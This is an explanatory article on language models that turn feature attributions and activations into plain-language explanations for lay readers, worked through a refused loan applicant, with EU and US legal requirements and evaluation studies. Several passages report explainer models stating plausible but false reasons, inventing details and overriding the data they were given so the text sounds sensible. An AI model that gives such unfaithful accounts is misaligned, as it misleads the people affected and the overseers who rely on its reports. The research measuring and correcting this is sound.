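# Using language models to explain the internal computations of AI systems to non-experts

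## What is translated, and what a good translation is

Language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots, can take a record of what an AI system computed and explain it in everyday words to someone who could not have read it, such as a loan applicant or a patient. The AI system being explained is the target model, and the language model that writes about it is the explainer. The explainer may be a separate system or a trained copy of the target. This work is part of explainable AI, a research field whose older methods mostly produce numbers and highlighted inputs.

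When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant sees only the word "refused", while the lender sees the model's score, such as 0.38 against a cut-off of 0.50. The model itself contains thousands of numbers, none of which is labelled with a meaning such as "too much debt".

If that model is a neural network, it works in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights that training has set, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after turning a negative total into zero. With three inputs:

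$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3)$$

Suppose the inputs are debt (0.9), missed payments (0.5) and income (0.4), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights are 0.5, 0.8 and −1.0. The neuron's value is then 0.45 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.45. Other neurons in the layer apply different weights to the same inputs, the next layer takes their results as its inputs, and the last layer produces the score. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes an input. A language model processes text in small pieces and holds a separate list for each position in the text.

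Anyone with access to such a system's network can look inside it, so the common name "black box" is slightly misleading. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and try any input they like. But they usually cannot tell what the numbers mean. According to MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, even the people who design these networks often do not understand how or why they work so well.

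The 0.45 above seems to mean something like "strain on the household budget" only because the example has three named inputs and a single layer. Anthropic's researchers found one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A high value on either neuron doesn't show which of these unrelated inputs was present. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern across neurons that stood for something more specific, such as legal language or Hebrew text. With so many more features than neurons, the meaning has to be in combinations of neurons, and someone who reads the values one at a time sees only fragments of it.

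### Three records to translate from

An explainer needs something to read, and the choice of record limits what the explanation can be about.

Feature attributions give each input feature a number for how much it moved one particular output. The best known, the SHAP value, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. For the refused applicant, the table might show debt at −0.14, missed payments at −0.09 and income at +0.05. The model being explained doesn't have to be a neural network. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had language models write short texts from SHAP tables for random forests (models that combine many decision trees), one of which sorted German borrowers into good and bad credit risks. Such a table relates the model's inputs to its output but doesn't describe the computation between them.

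Activations are the middle kind of record. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the growing family of tools that put activations into words *activation verbalisers*. They include activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Researchers built most of these tools for themselves and for auditors. Most studies with lay readers have used attributions or other simpler records, so the evidence about what non-experts can learn comes largely from the records that hold the least about the inside of the model.

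If the system being explained is itself a language model, people can also ask it why it answered as it did. Researchers disagree about whether its reply contains any information about how it produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about that process. But the explanations do seem to carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they had its explanations. A credit scorer that outputs only a number can't explain itself this way. If an applicant asks a general chatbot why the bank refused them, the chatbot is guessing, because it is a separate system.

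### Two steps, and what goes wrong in each

The applicant's letter is two steps away from the computation. Someone first derives a record from the model, and the explainer then turns that record into text for non-experts. Either step can lose or invent content, and the explainer can't correct mistakes from the first step without another source of information about the model.

The first step always loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that any interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so by definition leaves information out, which means the two will differ for some inputs. Suppose the credit model tolerates high debt except in people who have just changed jobs. An attribution table with one row for debt and one for time in the job doesn't show that the effect of debt depends on time in the job. Activations can be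 copied exactly, but someone has to choose which layer and position to copy them from, and the record leaves out whatever the network computed elsewhere.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens provide some of the clearest evidence on the second step. They gave four language models tables of the four most important features and asked for a short narrative. Another language model then extracted the rank, direction and value that each narrative stated for every feature, and the researchers compared these with the table. With unaltered tables, the models got the direction right for at least 96 percent of features. The researchers then reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, so that a table might imply that scoring more goals hurts a football team's chance of the man-of-the-match award. The narratives still stated the original direction for 15 to 31 percent of features, depending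 on the model, whereas a model that simply reported the table would almost never have done so.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the language models were changing the text to make it sound reasonable. In data on school students, the number of past failed classes had the highest rate of such corrections, and a positive effect for that feature is hard to explain. In this experiment, the corrections happened to undo a fake. If a real credit model had learned to reward missed payments, the same tendency would hide the defect that a reader most needs to know about.

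A narrative can match the SHAP table perfectly and still be wrong about the model if the table is wrong. The researchers state that they assume the table is correct, and they mention published criticisms of SHAP.

Explainers can also invent details when they translate activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in which the explainer's text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the passage, but a false statement about the model's internal reasoning is harder to catch, as Anthropic acknowledges, because there is no text to check it against.

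### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the target model computed. Much of the literature calls it faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or whether the explanation is faithful. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps the reader do what they need to do, such as contest a decision or spot a wrong one. Herrewijnen and colleagues call this actionability.

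The three come apart easily. Suppose the model refused the applicant mainly because she had moved house twice in a year.

A printout of every weight and activation behind her score has complete fidelity, but it will not persuade her of anything and she cannot use it.

A letter that gives her income as the reason is plausible but false. She may wait a year for a pay rise, apply again after another move and get the same refusal.

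Usefulness on its own is harder to picture. The best example is a hypothetical system from Jacovi and Goldberg that highlights words in a text to explain its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the more plausible highlights, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output. The explanations in this example still rely partly on plausibility. If the system highlighted random letters instead of content words, neither pattern would look like a convincing reason, but a user who noticed which pattern accompanied wrong outputs could still catch every mistake.

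This seems to conflict with the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both views can be right because they concern different actions. The random highlights help a loan officer decide whether to accept the output, but they would be useless or even harmful to an applicant trying to work out what to change. An explanation for the applicant therefore needs to be faithful in a way that a warning to staff does not. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a convincing account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

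The distinction also determines what counts as evidence. Asking people how good an explanation seems measures its plausibility, which depends on whom one asks. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader of a medical explanation in which a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. Timing or scoring people on a task they do with the explanation's help measures its usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reject both as tests of fidelity. They argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance at a task shows only that the explanations tend to look more convincing when the model is right, as the random highlights did.

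The remaining tests are on the model itself, and they are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and different stand-in measures can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. An explanation method might be faithful enough for one task but not another, or only for some kinds of input. A bank might find, for example, that its letters are reliable for ordinary applications but not for unusual ones.

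### Early attempts: a game, vision neurons and GPT-2

The first of three early projects, *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), from Mark Riedl's group at Georgia Tech, aimed openly at plausibility. The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud while they played Frogger, an arcade game about crossing a road and a river. They built a grammar from 225 pairs of moves and spoken reasons, and used its sentences to train a translation network. The network produced remarks in a player's voice that imitated human reasons, such as needing to wait for a gap. On the whole, 53 raters preferred these remarks to a bare announcement of the move or a display of numbers. But the network received only the map, the position and the move, not the playing agent's own calculations, and the paper states that the reasons need not reflect how the agent decided.

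*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes what individual neurons in image networks respond to. For each neuron, a system called MILAN collected the 15 images that activated it most and searched for a phrase that fitted the active regions but would not fit just any neuron. One result was "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Some descriptions were wrong, such as one that identified brass instruments as noodle dishes, and the researchers call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy. Still, they were accurate enough to act on. Deleting 13 neurons whose descriptions mentioned text raised a network's accuracy by 4.9 points on images with misleading written labels.

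*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, applied the idea to text. GPT-4 read passages alongside a GPT-2 neuron's activity and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then simulated the neuron from the description alone (The Decoder), and the description was scored by how well the simulation matched the real activity. OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that most of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly and that more than 1,000 reached 0.8.

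Even the high scores overstated how accurate the descriptions were. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the top descriptions. The neurons were active on only 64 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated the neurons fit the descriptions. For example, a "days of the week" neuron was active on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday. OpenAI's scoring had used ten passages per neuron, five chosen for high activity and five at random, so it would seldom have included a counterexample like that Thursday. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between inputs to see whether the model's output changed as the descriptions implied, and found no evidence that it did. The descriptions were about what a neuron's activity in the model tends to accompany, which can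 be quite different from what the model uses that activity for.

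## Deciding what the explanation must tell its reader

Researchers who suspect that a neuron's description is wrong can test it and discard it, as Huang and colleagues did, but a refused loan applicant gets one letter and cannot run the model again. Whoever builds an explainer therefore has to decide early who will read its text and what that person will do next, because this determines which record the explainer needs. A team that starts with the easiest record to produce may be unable to answer the reader's question.

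### Readers and what they do next

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites Liao and Varshney's list of five uses for explanations: debugging a model, assessing what a system can do, making an informed decision, contesting an outcome or finding a way to change it, and auditing for legal or ethical compliance. Lay readers mostly have aims other than debugging and auditing. Sometimes they need to take over when an automated system hands back control, a use the list doesn't include.

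An applicant who wants to contest a refusal is looking for a mistake or an unlawful reason. Suppose the credit bureau has recorded someone else's missed payments under her name. A letter that cites "your payment history" would describe the model accurately but wouldn't help her find the error. If it cited "three missed payments since January", she could spot the error at once. She needs the values that the model received and where they came from, and an attribution table may contain neither. Discrimination is harder to detect. The table can show that her postcode lowered her score, but not that postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. To find that out, the lender or an auditor has to compare outcomes across many applicants.

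If she wants to change her situation instead, she needs to know what would have got her approved. Attributions are a poor guide to this even when they are correct. Her score was 0.12 short of the cut-off and the table puts debt at −0.14, but this doesn't show that clearing her debts would have been enough. A SHAP value is an average effect measured against other applicants, not the effect of repaying a loan. To find that effect, the lender has to run the model again with the lower debt and anything else that would change with it (if she repays from savings, her savings fall too). Even then, the result holds only for the current model, which the lender may have retrained by the time she reapplies. She also can't make some of the changes that would have worked, such as being ten years older.

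A loan officer or doctor deciding whether to trust an output mainly needs to know how often the model is wrong on cases like this one. That information comes from test results broken down by type of case, and from checking whether this case resembles the training data. The reasons for the output can also help if the reader knows enough to recognise a bad one. A radiologist, for example, would see the problem if a diagnosis depended on the hospital's label in the corner of the scan.

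Someone taking over from a machine usually has the least time to read an explanation. A driver whose car hands back control needs to know, in a sentence or two, what is ahead, what the car was about to do and what it could not handle. This information comes from the car's sensor readings and planned actions, and an account of why it chose this lane ten seconds ago would only distract the driver. Someone taking over from a software agent that has been editing files or booking travel needs a list of what the agent has already done and which steps are irreversible. The main source for this list is the log of the agent's actions, and its activations are at most a supplement.

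### Why this and not that

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews research from philosophy and psychology, and is the usual starting point for understanding what people expect of an explanation. Miller concluded that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, but often don't say what the other thing is.

When the applicant asks "why did you refuse me?", she may mean "why didn't you approve me?" or "why refuse me when you approved my brother, who earns the same?" If her brother has the same debts but, unlike her, has never missed a payment, the answer to the second question is her missed payments, even though debt lowered her score by more.

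SHAP tables have a contrast built in. The values for one applicant add up to the gap between her score and the average score of a reference group:

$$\text{her score} - \text{average score} = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Here each $\phi$ is the SHAP value of one feature. A narrative written from the table explains why the applicant's score differs from the reference group's average, which may not be what she asked. If the group is all past applicants, it includes people the lender also refused. If the lender used only approved applicants, the SHAP values would be different for the same model, and the main reason might be too. Neither table would be wrong, but if the letter doesn't say which group was used, the reader has to assume one.

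Miller also found that people select when they explain an event, giving and expecting only one or two of its many causes. A credit model may use dozens of features, so someone has to choose which ones go in the letter, and those with the largest effects are not always the best choice. The feature that lowered her score most might be one she already knew about and cannot change, while one with a smaller effect might rest on an error in her file. The selection can also mislead her even if everything in the letter is true. If the letter lists two features that explain only a third of the gap, she may reasonably assume that fixing those two would fix the problem.

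The review's other main conclusion is that explaining is a social exchange. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the explainer supplies what the other person needs in the course of a conversation. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 professionals who wanted explanations to work in much this way. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them already used tools such as SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision to estimate which features mattered. They usually looked at the top five to eight features.

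Of the 26 interviewees, 24 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did. Twenty-five disliked being unable to have a conversation with an explanation, and 23 wanted a system that would remember the context and take follow-up questions. Twenty-four disliked having no way to tell how correct an explanation was. One of them said, "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation."

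The interviewees were not lay readers, and what people say they want is weaker evidence than what turns out to help them. Still, the complaint about accuracy probably applies even more strongly to the public. Only 11 of the interviewees said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method, including the ones they used at work. An applicant is no better able to judge a SHAP table. There is some experimental support for dialogue. In a study of 120 people, Zhang and colleagues found that an online conversation improved understanding where extra reading did not, although a human expert played the chatbot.

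A language model can easily keep such a conversation going, but it needs a record that contains the answer to each follow-up question. The attribution table doesn't contain the answer to "Would paying off my credit card have been enough?", so an explainer that cannot rerun the model should say that it doesn't know, though a fluent one may well guess. The interviewees' two wishes are therefore in some tension, because the more freely people can ask questions, the more often the correct reply will be that nobody has checked.

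### What the law requires

In the EU, the minimum that an explanation must contain comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and lawyers have long debated what that means in practice.

A dispute over a phone contract settled part of the debate. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so telling her the score would have left her more confused. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not explaining the check. The court that had to enforce this finding then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what exactly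 the company had to do.

In February 2025, the European Court of Justice held that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, according to the paragraph quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and giving her the algorithm does not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the contrastive answer that Miller describes. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the judgment provides for closed proceedings where trade secrets are an obstacle.

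The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of fidelity, so a letter with plausible but false reasons would not meet it.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, reads the judgment broadly. BEUC argues that an explanation has to enable people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. The explanation would include the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how those data led to the outcome, and would reveal failures such as a lack of effective human oversight. This is a campaigner's view of the law, but it shows the limits of an explainer that reads only the model. Nobody can work out from activations or attributions whether a member of staff reviewed the refusal, because that information is in the lender's files.

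The EU's AI Act adds a second right, set out in the official text of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. People can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer signs off a refusal based largely on the score.

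It is less clear whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. Formally, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change or postpone Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that start dates the Omnibus does not address stay the same.

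But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the group that includes credit assessment. An applicant probably can't rely on a right that concerns high-risk systems before the rules for classifying them apply. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use by the start date unless their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Under that wording, a private bank that keeps its current scoring model unchanged might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation of it. Lawyers could dispute both points, and for now the GDPR gives applicants in the EU a firmer legal basis.

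American lenders have an older and narrower duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that gives reasons for refusing credit to make them specific and include the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though it doesn't tell her whether the period was too short. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, issued guidance applying these duties to complex algorithms. Withdrawing that guidance would not remove the duty, which is in the regulation.

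### A specification for the refused loan

The specification below follows the stricter European standard on content and uses the American figure of four reasons. It doesn't require activations, because the applicant is asking about her data and the outcome. An auditor who suspected that the attributions left something out would need a different document.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Reader | The applicant, who has no technical training and may read the letter only once. |
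| Question | Why did the lender refuse this application instead of approving it, and what could she dispute or change? |
| Permitted claims | The data values that the model used, and their source. Up to four features that lowered her score, with the group she is compared to. A change that would have led to approval, with the date on which the lender tested it. The part that the score played in the decision, and whether a member of staff reviewed it. The letter makes no claims about what the model "thought", why a feature predicts missed repayments or whether a future application will succeed. |
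| Required evidence | A saved copy of the inputs. The attribution table and its reference group. A logged rerun of the model for every change that the letter suggests. The lender's own record of how it reached the decision. The explainer leaves out any statement that none of these supports. |

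## Turning feature attributions into a written explanation

Before a letter can list the features that lowered the applicant's score, someone has to calculate how much each one lowered it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only two features, her debt ratio (the share of her income that goes to debt) and one missed payment. The cut-off is still 0.50. The average score in the reference group is 0.60 and hers is 0.23, so the two features together must account for a difference of −0.37.

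### How SHAP divides the gap

The calculation starts with the average score the model would give her if it had only part of her file. To find the average when only her debt ratio is known, the lender keeps that ratio fixed, fills in the payment record of each applicant in the reference group in turn, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose this average is 0.45, and the average when only her missed payment is known is 0.52.

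The effect of the debt ratio depends on the order in which the lender adds the features. If the debt ratio comes first, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.45. If the missed payment is already there, adding the debt ratio takes the average from 0.52 to 0.23, almost twice as far. The SHAP value is the mean of the two changes:

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.45 - 0.60) + (0.23 - 0.52)\big] = -0.22$$

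$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.52 - 0.60) + (0.23 - 0.45)\big] = -0.15$$

The two values add up to −0.37, as they should. The method goes back to Lloyd Shapley's work in 1953 on how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they win together. For any number of features, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

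Here $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a set of features the lender has already added, and $v(S)$ is the average score with only those features known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to average over. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, finds the exact values without going through each set. For most other models, software estimates the values.

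A table like this doesn't show how features interact. Alone, the debt ratio would lower her score by 0.15 and the missed payment by 0.08, for a total of 0.23. The other 0.14 of the drop comes from having both, and the formula splits it equally between them.

### A faithful letter and a faulty one

A letter that keeps to the table might read:

> The model gave your application a score of 0.23. We approve applications that score 0.50 or more. The applicants we compared you with averaged 0.60. Your debt ratio accounts for 0.22 of the difference and your missed payment for 0.15. We have not tested what change would have led to approval.

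A language model could just as easily write this one, which is friendlier:

> Your score of 0.23 was below the 0.50 we need. The main reason is your debt ratio, because people who owe a lot tend to lose track of their bills. You have missed only one payment, which counted in your favour. If you bring your debt ratio down to 35 percent, we expect to approve you next time.

The missed payment lowered her score, so the second letter has the sign wrong, and anyone who compares it with the table will notice. The remark about losing track of bills is harder to check. It may well be true of some borrowers, but the table neither supports nor contradicts it. The table also can't support the advice, which is the sentence she is most likely to act on.

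### Why the values do not show what to change

A SHAP value is an average effect, as the previous section explained, so it doesn't show what lowering her debts would do. Two models can even give her exactly the same SHAP values now and different scores at a debt ratio of 35 percent. Suppose her own debt ratio is 50 percent, and that the reference group divides equally between ratios of 50, 35 and 20 percent, whatever people's payment records. These are the scores for someone with a missed payment:

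| Debt ratio | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (hers) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 35% | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The other averages in the calculation can match too. At 35 percent, model A approves her but model B refuses her, so the advice in the second letter is right for only one of the two lenders.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for moderately complex models, SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably show how the model would respond to different inputs. In tests on neural networks trained on real tabular data, SHAP was close to random guessing at finding the change a person should make. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the person's own data sometimes did better.

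A different attribution method would not remove the problem entirely. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that no method can always point towards a change that works and also vary smoothly between applicants. For example, a model might refuse only medium-sized loans. Applicants near the bottom of that range should ask for less, and those near the top should ask for more. If the attribution changes smoothly between them, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no direction.

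### From table to text

Researchers developed the procedure for writing narratives from feature attributions in 2023 and 2024. A developer computes the attributions, keeps the few largest, and puts them in a prompt with the meaning of each feature and perhaps some sample texts. A language model writes a draft from the prompt, a program or a second language model grades it, and the first model revises the draft or starts again.

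In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) built XAIstories, an early system of this kind that used GPT-4 and had no grading step. To produce its "SHAPstories", they gave GPT-4 a description of the dataset, an explanation of SHAP values, the prediction and a table of values. They asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made the prediction, in at most eight sentences and covering only the most important features.

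Lay readers found the stories convincing, but one published example describes an applicant as living in his own house when his file lists him as renting. Five of the data scientists who reviewed SHAPstories objected that the texts made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, which one of them called "postulating beyond the facts."

The system's "CFstories" start from a counterfactual, which is a minimal change to the input that alters the decision. Martens and colleagues used them to explain misclassified photographs. A program divided each photo into labelled segments, blurred them one at a time and reran the classifier after each change. In one case, the classifier had misclassified a lighthouse as a missile, but changed its answer when the program blurred a cloud. GPT-4 then suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The test shows that the cloud affected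 the decision, but GPT-4's explanation of why is a guess. Without the test result, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's elongated shape and didn't mention the cloud.

A lender can do the equivalent by rerunning the credit model with a debt ratio of 35 percent. At least for that change, the result shows whether the credit model behaves like model A or model B, which the SHAP values could not show.

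### Sample texts and a grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added sample texts and automatic grading. GPT-4o both writes the explanations and grades them. The Narrator writes from a sentence of context, a list giving each feature's name, value and SHAP contribution, and a few sample narratives in the style the user wants. The Grader awards up to four points each for accuracy (agreement with the SHAP list), completeness, fluency (similarity to the samples) and conciseness (measured by word count).

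The researchers generated 2,197 narratives about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malicious PDF files and school students. Without sample narratives, the simplest prompt got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. In one narrative, for example, the living area had raised a price "by 16382.07 units". With five hand-written samples, fluency and conciseness both rose above 3.6, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best total, 15.0 out of 16, came from using one hand-written sample and three generated by GPT-4o. The system kept those three only because the Grader gave them perfect or nearly perfect grades. The same Grader also scored the final narratives, so some of the gain may reflect its biases.

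The Grader matched human labels for accuracy on 96 percent of 50 test narratives. Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions using the same 50, so agreement would probably be lower on new ones. It gave one set of narratives about PDF files an average accuracy of zero. The researchers suspect that phrases such as "the larger file size" caused this, because the Grader had no information about what size was normal. It also marked as inaccurate a correct description of a mushroom model that had treated the absence of odour as a sign of poison. Explingo can hide low-scoring narratives and show a chart instead, which is sensible if the grades are right.

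Newer prompts include the missing comparisons. Those in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) list the average or distribution among accepted applicants beside each of the applicant's own values. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a borrower that his requested 48 months was "dramatically longer" than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants. This is easy to follow, but the letter can mix two comparisons if the SHAP values behind it are calculated relative to all applicants, not just approved ones.

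To write such a letter, the language model needs part of the applicant's profile, and details in that profile can bias the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain adverse decisions to 400 people in datasets on credit, employment and education. The scoring models had not used characteristics such as sex, age or race. The researchers disclosed these to the language models, withheld them, or swapped them while leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. With this information, the language models gave less explanation to some groups that have faced discrimination or that stereotypes link to worse outcomes, or described those groups more negatively.

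Withholding the characteristics removed most of these differences, but not the differences in fidelity. Those arose because other values in the file, some of them more common in one group than another, prompted plausible but false statements. A more faithful language model solved that part of the problem. A lender that has audited its scoring model for discrimination would therefore still need to audit the letters.

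### Checking the text and sending it back

A single accuracy grade doesn't show what is wrong with a text. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, whose extraction method the first section described, score rank, sign (the direction of the effect) and value separately, with the same formula:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{features the text describes correctly}}{\text{features the text describes}}$$

The value check skips any feature if the text gives no figure for it. The faulty letter to the loan applicant would score 100 percent for rank, 50 percent for sign and 100 percent for value. Its invented reason and unsupported advice would not affect these scores.

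With unaltered tables, all four language models in the 2024 study matched the table on at least 82 percent of ranks and 96 percent of values, and GPT-4o matched it on at least 90 percent of ranks. Members of the research team, writing from the same tables, did better than most of the models on ranks (94 to 97 percent) and slightly worse on values (93 to 95 percent). Replacing the detailed instructions with a short prompt containing the same data lowered rank agreement by 13 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. In a small test, the extraction step flagged all 60 narratives that the researchers had generated from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

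Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect invented reasons using perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 reasons that they had edited by hand to make less sensible. It didn't rise consistently for narratives written from falsified tables, probably because the language models still wrote reasonable-sounding text. Even a perfect version of this measure would test only plausibility, so it wouldn't flag the remark about losing track of bills.

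Checking rank, sign and value doesn't catch omissions. A letter that mentioned only the debt ratio could score perfectly on all three while leaving out 41 percent of the gap. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, measures how much of the total SHAP attribution a narrative covers. The system's narratives covered 94 percent.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, March 2026) used the rank, sign and value checks in a revision loop. It started with 100 narratives on five datasets, deliberately chosen as the worst of four batches from an older DeepSeek model. In the simplest design, an evaluator reported which features had errors and of what type, and a writer revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with reported errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. This was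 the best result among 25 combinations of five language models and five designs.

Claude did worse with more elaborate feedback. When a critic spelled out each correction, nine narratives still had reported errors, although some of those reports were mistaken. The other four language models did better with a critic. Adding an agent to improve the text's flow undid nearly all the progress and left 28 narratives with errors. For instance, the agent could recommend grouping similar features, so they no longer appeared in order of importance.

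One of the original errors resembles those in the earlier experiment with falsified tables, except that nobody had tampered with this table. The SHAP table showed that a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage. The language model had replaced a real finding about the target model with common sense. In He and Martens's tests, revision corrected errors of this type.

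The final count of three depends on the evaluator. He and Martens examined its false alarms but did not look for faulty texts it might have passed, because checking every passed text by hand was impractical. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote the text and extracted the claims from it, so it could have missed ambiguities in its own writing. He and Martens also had five language models extract the claims and vote, which improved the results for four of the five models that wrote the texts.

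### Which choices affect quality

Developers also have to choose a language model to write the explanation, a prompt and an attribution method. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues' *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compared these choices in 660 explanations of weekly electricity forecasts for a French household. The study used four forecasting models, three language models and eight prompting strategies, with SHAP attributions, LIME attributions or none. Two language models scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

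The choice of language model mattered most. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B 3.90. A plain instruction with no samples averaged 4.35. Generating several drafts and combining them raised this to 4.44 but used seven times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). Adding samples to the plain instruction lowered the accuracy score from 4.70 to 4.33, which fits what Zytek and colleagues found.

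Giving the writer SHAP attributions barely changed the texts' scores for relevance to lay users (4.32 with them, 4.31 without) or accuracy (4.53 and 4.49). Only relevance to experts improved clearly, from 3.78 to 3.97. Yet a writer without attributions has no record of how the forecasting model weighed its inputs and can only guess. Accuracy is judged against whatever information the writer received, so a text that contains nothing about the model's reasoning can still score well. A lender that relied on scores like these could drop the SHAP table from its letters and see little change in the scores.

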